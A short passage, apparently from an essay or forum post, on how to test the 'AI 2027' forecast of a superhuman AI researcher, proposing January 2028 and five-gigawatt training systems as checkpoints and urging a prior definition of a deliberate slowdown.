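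The first objection is much weaker now. Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI down, so January 2028 is a good date to check their forecast.

Valentine's test needs replacing, because the situation already feels very different from mid-2025. A commenter suggested checking whether AI companies have started building five-gigawatt training systems by 2027 or 2028, which would be easier to verify. Forecasters should also write down now what would count as a deliberate slowdown. Valentine foresaw that if *AI 2027*'s forecast failed, people could say that its warning had worked, and without a definition agreed beforehand nobody could disprove that.
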